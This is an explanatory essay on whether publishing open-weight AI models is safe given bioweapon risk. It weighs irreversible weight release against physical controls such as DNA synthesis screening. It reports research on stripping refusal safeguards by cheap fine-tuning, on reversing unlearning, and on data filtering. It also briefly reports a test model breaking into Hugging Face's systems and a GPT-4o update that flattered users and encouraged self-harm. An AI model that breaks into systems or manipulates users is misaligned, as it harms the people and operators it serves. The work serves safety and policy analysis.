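# Open-Weight AI Models and Biological Weapons: Irreversible Release and Adjustable Physical Controls

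## What is the disagreement about?

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms or toxins that people use deliberately to kill or injure. Since about 2023, governments, AI companies and biosecurity researchers have worried that AI models could help more people make these weapons, and they have disagreed about what to restrict. One camp would restrict access to synthetic DNA, laboratory equipment and samples of dangerous organisms. It holds that if those stay hard to get, developers can go on publishing AI models for anyone to download. Critics answer that a government can tighten a rule on DNA orders next year, but nobody can take back a model that people all over the world have already copied.

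### Weights, access and safeguards

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or change it by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama models or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use at all to releases that include the training data and code. The most important point on that scale for this dispute is where the weights become downloadable. People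 often call any model with downloadable weights "open source", though most such releases leave out the training data and code.

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping with harmful work. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests or by keeping material about pathogens out of its training data. Other safeguards operate around the model, such as filters that check questions and answers, or staff who look for suspicious accounts and close them. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, gives an example of the second kind. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found five cases of worrying biological research among its users and blocked them, which it could do because every question passed through its own service. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company handles the questions. *Artificial intelligence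 and biosecurity* (2026) points out that monitoring, revoking access and screening outputs all depend on the developer still controlling the deployment.

Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and publishing the weights lets people who can't afford that study the model and build on it. Bengio and colleagues mention that people can adapt open models to minority languages and keep sensitive data on their own machines. More outsiders can also look for flaws. Anyone who argues for withholding weights has to weigh the loss of these benefits against any gain in safety.

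### From intent to attack

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American policy research organisation, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway to a biological attack. A person would still have to obtain materials; design, build and test an agent; turn it into a weapon; and release it. Different controls act at each of these four broad stages.

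| Stage | What it requires | Controls that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowing what to make, and working out why an experiment failed | Model safeguards, decisions about releasing weights, limits on sensitive data |
| Materials | DNA or RNA, organisms, reagents, equipment | Synthesis screening, lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, export rules |
| Production | A laboratory, skilled people, repeated testing | Laboratory oversight, customer checks at laboratories for hire |
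| Release | Getting the agent to its victims | Early detection, medical response, tracing the attacker |

Physical controls here are rules on who may obtain the DNA, organisms, equipment and reagents that biological work needs. The best known is synthesis screening. Biologists routinely send sequences to companies that make the DNA to order. In 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000. They began with DNA fragments that a commercial laboratory mailed to them, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Such an order reveals what the customer wants and who the customer is, which is why IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* treats synthetic DNA as the most promising place to intervene. A company that screens checks the sequence and the buyer before shipping, and it can report a suspicious buyer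 to the police.

Other physical controls apply to listed pathogens and toxins. The United States regulates 63 under its select agent rules, and CSIS puts the total at about 150 when export-controlled items are included. Benchtop synthesizers make DNA or RNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so there may be no outside company to check the order, and controls have to apply to the machine or its supplies.

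The physical obstacles go beyond materials. Harvard's Belfer Center counts trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental testing among the remaining barriers, and warns that insiders and vendors who don't screen can weaken these barriers.

### The case for controlling materials first

The materials-first position says that society should address the risk of biological weapons through physical controls rather than restrictions on AI models. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, made this case in early 2024, arguing mainly that restrictions on models would be hard to enforce. To ensure that no malicious person could get help from a model, a government would have to clear the internet of open models and of the datasets and free software that somebody could use to build another. Ball thought this would take something like China's national firewall. Ordinary rules on developers would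 not be enough, because terrorists would ignore them even if legitimate companies complied. He also distrusted limits based on computing power, which some proposals use to decide which models count as dangerous, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing power.

Physical supplies look much easier to police. Making a weapon takes specialised equipment that comes through specialised supply chains, and a regulator can be strict with those without interfering much in speech or research. Ball wanted export rules for DNA synthesis machines, compulsory synthesis screening, identity checks on the customers of data centres and automated laboratories, and diplomacy to get other countries to do the same. He accepted that these measures would leave some risk. He also accepted standards for AI in particular uses, such as medical devices, but rejected a rule that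 models may exist only if they meet some standard.

There are other arguments for this position. A DNA company that screens its orders doesn't need to know whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, an open one or a textbook, so screening keeps working when model safeguards fail. It also applies to users of biological design tools, which are AI systems that work with proteins or genetic sequences rather than mainly with ordinary text. These tools take less computing power to train and their makers often publish them, so rules written with chatbots in mind may do little about them, as *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) argues. DNA synthesis security is also neglected. IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work on it full-time, so a modest amount of money and attention might make a large difference.

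Ball also doubted that chatbots gave much uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. He was judging the models of early 2024, and that judgement is now dated. His argument about supply chains doesn't depend on it, because even a user who got excellent advice from a model would still need physical materials.

Developers reason in a similar way when they decide what to publish. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its model's chemical-weapons risk as "Limited", taking into account real-world barriers and the comparable capability that people can already get elsewhere. The second consideration concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. The rating covers chemistry and is a developer's assessment of its own product, but both considerations come up constantly in arguments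 about biology.

### The critics' four premises

A critic can accept nearly all of this. DNA screening may be the best single measure available, and it may still be a mistake to publish a dangerous model on the strength of it. The critics' argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo the publication of weights.
2. Governments and suppliers can tighten physical controls later.
3. Evidence about the danger will arrive in the meantime.
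4. Withholding keeps the choice open, because others will not supply the same capability first.

If all four hold, a developer can withhold a model's weights now and still publish them next year, but it cannot recall them after publishing. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until better information arrives. On this view, a developer that publishes now and relies on physical controls cannot undo the release if those controls turn out to be weak.

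The first premise has wide support. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copy of a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant obstacle for casual users. But deletion does little to stop a determined person once copies exist elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "irreversibility dilemma" and concludes that it makes everything a developer does before release more important.

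The second point is awkward for the critics because materials-first advocates can use it too. Rules on DNA orders do change, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces the American ones from voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action. A materials-first advocate can argue that if governments can tighten supply rules whenever danger appears, developers can publish now and governments can tighten the rules then. The critics would tighten first and publish once the physical barriers are good enough. Which order makes sense depends on how quickly rules can change, whether anyone gets a warning before serious harm, and whether new rules can reach equipment and materials that people already own.

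Evidence on the third premise has been arriving, and it is mixed. In December 2024, a team from Stanford, MIT and other institutions published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which found no immediate risk from the language models of the time and called for more precise accounts of how a model would add to physical harm. By April 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its own models were approaching the level it labels high risk, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. In February 2026, the non-profit Active Site published a randomised trial that gave 153 people with minimal experience in biology laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. AI models gave them no significant uplift, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The trial tested 2025 models on novices, so it can't show how much later models would help, or how much models help people with more experience.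 A developer that had permanently fixed its policy at any of these points would soon have had reason to reconsider it.

It is harder to say what form the decisive evidence would take. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the European think tank CFG, warns that the dangers of these models may become clear only after a major misuse. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants a layered system of defence in place before AI-enabled weapons become "demonstrably effective". If the evidence is an epidemic, it will be much less useful to people who waited for it before acting.

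The fourth premise is probably the most open to challenge, because it is about what other people will do and a developer controls only its own release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists several questions that release arguments leave unresolved, including whether current access controls restrict the actors of greatest concern at all. It also points out that two equally capable models can call for different release decisions if, for example, people can easily get a substitute for only one of them.

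### Two replies, aimed at different premises

People who favour open release often say that safeguards on published models don't last, and there is good evidence for this. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Researchers are trying to make built-in safeguards survive deliberate changes to a model's weights, a property called tamper resistance, but Guerra isn't sure they will ever succeed.

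This is a strong objection to relying on safeguards, but it fails as an objection to withholding models, because withholding doesn't depend on safeguards inside a published model. If anything, it helps the critics by strengthening the first premise. A developer that publishes a model irrevocably releases whatever the model can do once someone removes its safeguards, including what the original version refused to do.

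The other common reply is that the capability will spread anyway. CFG describes a case in which one developer judged its open-weight release safe under its own framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open-weight models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's performance is called the capability lag.

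The fourth premise is seriously in doubt here. If a rival will publish an equivalent model next month, holding back delays access by only a month, and the developer gives up the benefits of release for very little. How much holding back achieves depends on the lag in biology specifically, which general tests may not measure well. But the same reply could justify every release, because each developer can say that its own model adds almost nothing to what others have published. Bengio and colleagues warn that such small additions can build up into a large increase in total risk.

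Together, the two replies make a stronger case for controlling materials first than either does alone. If safeguards can be removed and someone will publish model weights regardless, most of the remaining control lies in the physical stages of making a weapon.

The disagreement is about whether screening DNA orders, with the gaps it has now, is enough to justify publishing a model that might help someone build a weapon. Hardly anyone in the dispute opposes screening itself, and many want safeguards on models as well. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the US Congress to make synthesis screening compulsory. All three run companies that put safeguards on their own models. CSIS treats model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as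 two points of control and wants both. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues for securing synthesis because some developers will publish models with no safeguards.

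## What can still be undone after model weights are published?

The critics' first premise, that nobody can undo the publication of weights, is true of the file itself. But using the file means running it, and a large model needs expensive hardware and often the help of other companies. Those companies can change their practices after a release, and governments can require them to. How much this achieves depends on whom they are trying to stop.

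A closed model can be recalled after release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required an export licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the government had in effect withdrawn a technology from the whole world. Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

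Developers use the same control for ordinary repairs. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the model flatter its users and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no earlier version to return them to.

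After publication, control splits up among many people, most of whom have never dealt with the developer:

| What someone might try to reverse | Who could still act | Whom it would affect | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the file | Each person who holds one | Holders who agree to delete | Everyone else with a copy |
| Public hosting | Hosting sites, courts | Casual users, companies that want an official source | People who have the file or can find a mirror |
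| Commercial serving | Companies that run the model for customers | Customers without suitable hardware | Anyone who runs it privately |
| Access to hardware | Chip sellers, data centres, export regulators | Buyers of large amounts of computing power | Small renters, owners of existing machines |
| Safeguards | The developer, by issuing a new version | Users who choose to switch | Users who keep the old version |
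| Monitoring and account bans | Each hosting company, for its own customers | People who use that company | Private users, and banned users who go elsewhere |
| Legal liability | Prosecutors, courts, the developer as licensor | Identifiable people and firms within reach | Anonymous or foreign users, and people already planning murder |

### Three attempts to take a model back

After publishing a model's weights, a company can delete the download page, and several have. But this doesn't remove copies that others have already made. Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and in early March somebody posted the weights as a torrent. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried copies. Some of those pages came down, but the torrent kept circulating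 and hobbyists kept building on the model.

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew it within about a day, saying they had missed a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded it, and some re-uploaded copies to Hugging Face. In August 2024, Runway deleted its repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Software that downloaded the model from that repository stopped working until users pointed it to a copy hosted elsewhere.

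According to contemporary accounts, copies survived all three withdrawals. There is no way to count files on private drives, so nobody knows how many. But these cases don't show what a determined government could do, because Meta and Microsoft were acting alone, and Microsoft's licence had allowed people to share the model. If possessing a particular set of weights became a crime, most people would delete them and most websites would refuse to carry them.

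That would not deter people who were already planning a crime. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People still use these models even though making such images is a serious crime in many countries and police put real effort into catching offenders.

A recall would also have to cover models derived from the original. Developers often train published weights further and release the result under a new name. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and form the base of roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, National Law Review reports. One user can download the same file many times, but the share of derivatives gives a fair idea of how widely the weights have spread. A model's origin isn't always obvious. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026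 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding, and its configuration files revealed that it was based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Anyone trying to recall DeepSeek V3 would have to find Rakuten's model and every unannounced private version too.

### Companies that run the model for others

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, by paying a company that runs the models on its own machines. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report with figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A government could reach all of that traffic by regulating a fairly small number of businesses.

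Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for banning models that fail a safety assessment, on the grounds that ordinary users need a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company like Amazon to run them, and American law applies to both. A ban would drive such a model underground, where ordinary companies would have little interest in it. The article acknowledges that offshore facilities would remain a gap and suggests closing it through international cooperation, especially with China.

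The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Private hosting is also a problem for the congressional report, which warns that its OpenRouter figures could drastically understate how widely people use these models, because running one on private infrastructure leaves no billing record.

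Banning companies from hosting a published model, as a defence against biological weapons, would mainly restrict the wrong people. Start-ups, which have legal and reputational reasons to comply, would lose the model, while anyone willing to download it from an illegal mirror would still have it. The ban might stop an attacker who could not set up a large model alone, and such people may well exist, but the same person might otherwise have used a commercial service that filters requests and keeps records. Once a model is widely available, requiring hosting companies to watch for dangerous requests could be more useful than forbidding them to offer it.

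### What the developer can no longer fix or see

When the developer of a closed model finds a hole in its safeguards, it can change the filter and the change applies to the next question anyone asks. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version and ask people to switch. Someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to. The old version still works, and the user can switch off any filter that came with it. (How well the safeguards trained into the weights hold up is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

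Bans like the ones Anthropic imposed are also easy to escape. A company that hosts an open-weight model can close an account, but the customer can move to another host or run the model privately, and nobody is responsible for warning other hosts.

The argument for waiting assumes that evidence about the danger will arrive, but some of the best evidence comes from watching what people try to do with a model, and developers lose that monitoring when they publish the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to track where open-weight models go and what people use them for, which makes it harder to study the risks or find good places to intervene. A developer that publishes weights therefore loses much of the information that would show whether the decision was a mistake, as well as the ability to reverse it.

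Outsiders can study the internals of a published model. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a release that let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Publication therefore helps people learn what a model can do, but makes it harder to learn how people are using it. For biology, information about use is probably scarcer, since a laboratory can test a model's answers whenever it likes but can't easily find out who has been asking.

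Private use also has advantages for defenders. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate. According to the Atlantic Council, hosted models blocked the work, so the company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. The hosted models' filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The open-weight model was useful because no outside company could interfere, and it would be useful to a terrorist for the same reason.

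### Licences and lawsuits

Most open-weight models come with a licence, and some licences forbid military or harmful uses. The developer can sue someone who breaks the licence, if it can identify them and get them into court. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence explicitly prohibited it. The paper concludes that access to the weights matters more for policy than legal restrictions on their use.

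That seems right for deliberate attackers, since a person prepared to start an epidemic will not worry about breach of contract. Liability works better on companies. A hosting firm that might have to pay for harm done through its service has a reason to screen its customers, and a developer facing similar liability has a reason to test more carefully before its next release. But many models pass through several developers in different countries before anyone uses them, and Casper and colleagues note that long supply chains make it hard to decide who was responsible.

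### How much hardware does it take?

After release, the best hope for practical control may be the hardware needed to run the model. Large models don't run on ordinary laptops, mainly because the computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory while it works. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, a model with one trillion weights (also called parameters) needs about 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H200, a current accelerator (a specialised chip for AI work), has 141 GB of memory. Eight of them fit in a single server and hold 1,128 GB, which is enough for the weights and leaves about 128 GB for the text the model is working on.

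Users can reduce the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer bits, though this usually makes the model less accurate. Larger models need more memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

| Model size | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Minimum number of 141 GB accelerators |
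|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 4 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 4 | 1,400 GB | 10 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 8 | 2,800 GB | 20 |

Few individuals own such a machine, but many companies rent them out by the hour. A government could require data centres to check who their customers are, as Ball proposed in his case for physical controls. An earlier American proposal for cloud companies to report on certain customers never took effect, but the idea is not technically difficult.

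An identity check would give a data centre's operator only a customer's name, a payment and a record that the customer used eight accelerators for a few days. Thousands of legitimate customers would have similar records. To find out that one customer was running a particular model and asking it about viruses, the operator would have to inspect the customer's work, and companies with confidential data would object strongly. The check would still deter some people and give investigators records to search after an attack.

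The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets around controls on AI chips by using the chips through the cloud. If firms seeking enough computing power to train a leading model could do this, one person who wants a single server should find it easier. Smaller models need even less hardware, so hardware is a meaningful obstacle only for the largest ones.

### Which export controls survive publication?

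Governments usually use export controls to keep dangerous technology from foreigners, and in January 2025 the United States extended them to the weights of the most advanced AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already "published", according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason, that nobody can contain a model's distribution once it is public. The Commerce Department was not enforcing the rule even for closed models.

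Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The most promising one is the computing power that developers need to train new models. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes how American policy has been moving from blocking shipments of chips to restricting remote access to them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some operators that already do this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

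There are early signs that restricting overseas computing has an effect. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that GLM-5.5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had missed its expected November release, and one unnamed source thought the new restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said losing all overseas computing power could stretch the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Both estimates are anonymous, and Zhipu was already behind schedule. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expects the effect to vary by company because some rely much less on chips abroad.

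Training a flagship model takes far more computing power than running one. A regulator who watches for very large buyers of computing power can therefore delay the next open-weight model, but will hardly notice someone using one that has already been published.

Governments can also control publication itself. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports and required companies to register such exports during the consultation, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft covers models with at least two trillion parameters, among other thresholds, but leaves out access through websites and other hosted services, as Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Kimi K3 is over that size. It isn't yet clear what would count as exporting a model, but if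 posting weights online does, China could stop Moonshot from publishing K3's successor, though it could do nothing about copies of K3 already taken abroad.

### What time does to a released model

A published model that can explain why an experiment failed in 2026 will still be able to explain it in 2036, even though newer models soon overtake it. By late 2026 the leading public closed model scored 65 on a widely used index of AI performance and the leading Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Someone trying to grow a virus has less reason to care about that gap than a company choosing a coding assistant does, because the laboratory work does not get harder when a better model comes out.

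A published model may well become more capable years after its release. Users can connect it to better search tools and scientific software, or let it make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one. They can also train it further. Uren reports that Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a more capable one, could pass some of a 2028 model's ability to weights published in 2026, although the leading American companies are now trying to prevent this. The hardware needed to run an old model also gets cheaper as accelerators improve.

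All of this makes the test before release less reliable, because the developer can measure only what the model does with the tools available at the time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who warned Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limitation is less serious for a closed model, because its developer can run the test again next year and act on the result.

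People can still tighten physical controls after a model's weights are published, as the materials-first camp would point out. But for as long as anyone keeps a copy, those controls have to be adequate against the model and any later improvements to it.

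## Do the safeguards in released models last?

The burden on physical controls depends on how much a published model will help someone who wants to misuse it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but in most models anyone with modest skills can undo that training. Publishing the weights would be much less risky if the training lasted.

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. If the collection includes virology papers, the model learns some virology. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It teaches the model to turn down certain requests, which the model can do without forgetting any virology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that compares this kind of late training to a thin "wrapper" around abilities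 that remain underneath. A little more training, this time to answer those requests, makes the abilities available again.

Filters around the model are easier still to get rid of, since people who run the weights themselves can simply leave them out.

Some open-weight models refuse very little in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications) when the non-profit SaferAI tested it. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

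### How much tampering can they withstand?

In *TamperBench*, a project led by the University of Waterloo and the AI security non-profit FAR.AI, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly it complied. They also required a tampered model to keep at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without that condition, the results would have overstated the danger, because crude tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but knows very little. One model's knowledge score fell from 59 percent to 18 percent when the testers dropped the condition.

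Even with the condition, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Five of them were versions that other researchers had hardened, and most of these did about as badly as the ordinary version. The best of the five lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it had lost more than half of its knowledge score before any tampering, so few people would want to use it.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls the 21 models some of the most popular available, but none had more than 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 350 times larger. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to tamper with. RAND tested open-weight models whose capabilities it considered quite comparable to those of frontier models, and found that removing their safeguards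 was trivial and cheap. It concluded that many capable actors could obtain such a model and strip its safeguards.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that cutting a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to roughly 1 percent cost less than $200. It also describes Tech Against Terrorism's pilot test of 27 models, including two whose safeguards had already been removed. Those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests for help with terrorism. The article says that safeguards are harder to remove from larger models and that removing them can make a model perform worse, although researchers have removed them from a model with a trillion parameters.

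These tests show that a user who wants a model to comply can make it do so, but they don't measure how dangerous the answers were for biology. Hossain and colleagues used many kinds of harmful requests, and a convincing answer may still fail in a laboratory.

They may even overstate the obstacle, because only one person has to remove a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Many of those people presumably just dislike being refused. But once somebody posts a modified version, the next user only needs to know how to download a file.

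Researchers have tried to go further than refusal by making a finished model forget a subject, a method called unlearning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, write that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Developers of defences often report that their own withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them.

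A malicious user will have the stripped model, so a developer ought to test that version before publishing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models, but few other developers seem to take the problem as seriously. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

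### Leaving the knowledge out

If the problem is that the knowledge stays in the weights, a developer could try to keep it out. O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this by removing documents about dangerous biology from the pretraining data.

The researchers filtered the documents in two stages. A program first searched for words on a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90 percent of documents passed without further checks. A small AI classifier, which the team had trained on examples labelled by experts, then read the rest and decided which were dangerous. The process added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught. This removed between 8 and 10 percent of all documents, inevitably including a lot of harmless science.

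The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One model learned from the full collection and the others from filtered versions. The team compared them on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on this set, when guessing should score 25. The team therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the list of options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version.

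Outside biology, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

Next they attacked their own models by training them further on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Ordinary companies often train an open-weight model further on their own documents, which can accidentally wear away a refusal safeguard. When the team trained its models on unrelated encyclopaedia text, the filtered ones still lacked knowledge of biological threats, while the leading alternative defence quickly stopped working.

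But a model that has never learned a fact can still use it if the user supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Another safeguard, applied after pretraining, stopped them from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when the testers both supplied the text and trained the model further.

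O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this gap may matter less than it seems, because anyone who can find the right paper for the model could also read it. That is a fair point about experts, but a novice may find the paper and not understand it, and explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best. A model connected to a search engine could also find the paper by itself. Filtering therefore looks more useful for keeping a model from revealing hard-to-find facts than for keeping it from helping with facts that are already public.

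### Is 10,000 steps enough?

O'Brien and colleagues admit that their figure is not very large in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run several thousand. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one complete attack of the kind in *Deep Ignorance* would take roughly ten hours on a rented modern accelerator and cost about $50.

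That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text could be the main obstacle, since the question set and accompanying documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Truly dangerous text might be harder to assemble, and whoever assembled it would need to know what to include. Nobody has measured how good the text would have to be. If assembling it takes an expert and tens of thousands of dollars, filtering would stop most lone amateurs but not a state or a well-funded group.

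The need for machine learning expertise is a weaker barrier than it was in 2025. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering for an attacker, which leaves money as the main obstacle.

It is unclear whether filtering works on the much larger models that people worry about. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on a language model with more than 6.9 billion parameters. Several big developers say they filter their training data but give few details. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering did not work in gpt-oss.

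Smaller experiments are somewhat encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, and found that filtering worked better on larger models. They still call it a blunt instrument, because it can't separate text that teaches a dangerous skill from other text on the same subject.

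Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a second measure. They filtered out medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology, and at regular intervals during pretraining they also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed text. For their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make it predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data for a model of that size. Filtering alone also got no harder to undo as the models grew. Models of every size became worse at ordinary biology questions, which matters if an open release is meant to help biologists.

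Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text. Some developers of these biological design tools already leave out data on viruses. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data from which viral proteins had been removed. The removal hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models, but barely changed performance on other proteins. Restoring what the largest model had lost cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, unlike in the medical experiment, but remained trivial for anyone who had the missing sequences.

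*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also stresses the limits of excluding data as a safeguard for biological design tools. For language models, filtering training data is the most durable safeguard anyone has demonstrated, and developers who plan to publish weights have good reason to use it. It makes misuse harder, though nobody has yet measured how much harder on a leading model. For biological design tools, the added difficulty seems too small to rely on.

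### If safeguards come off anyway, why withhold a model?

For a determined user, a model released with refusal training is little different from one released without it. The "stripped anyway" reply supports only this conclusion. Withholding the weights would be useless only if the same user could get the same help from the closed version.

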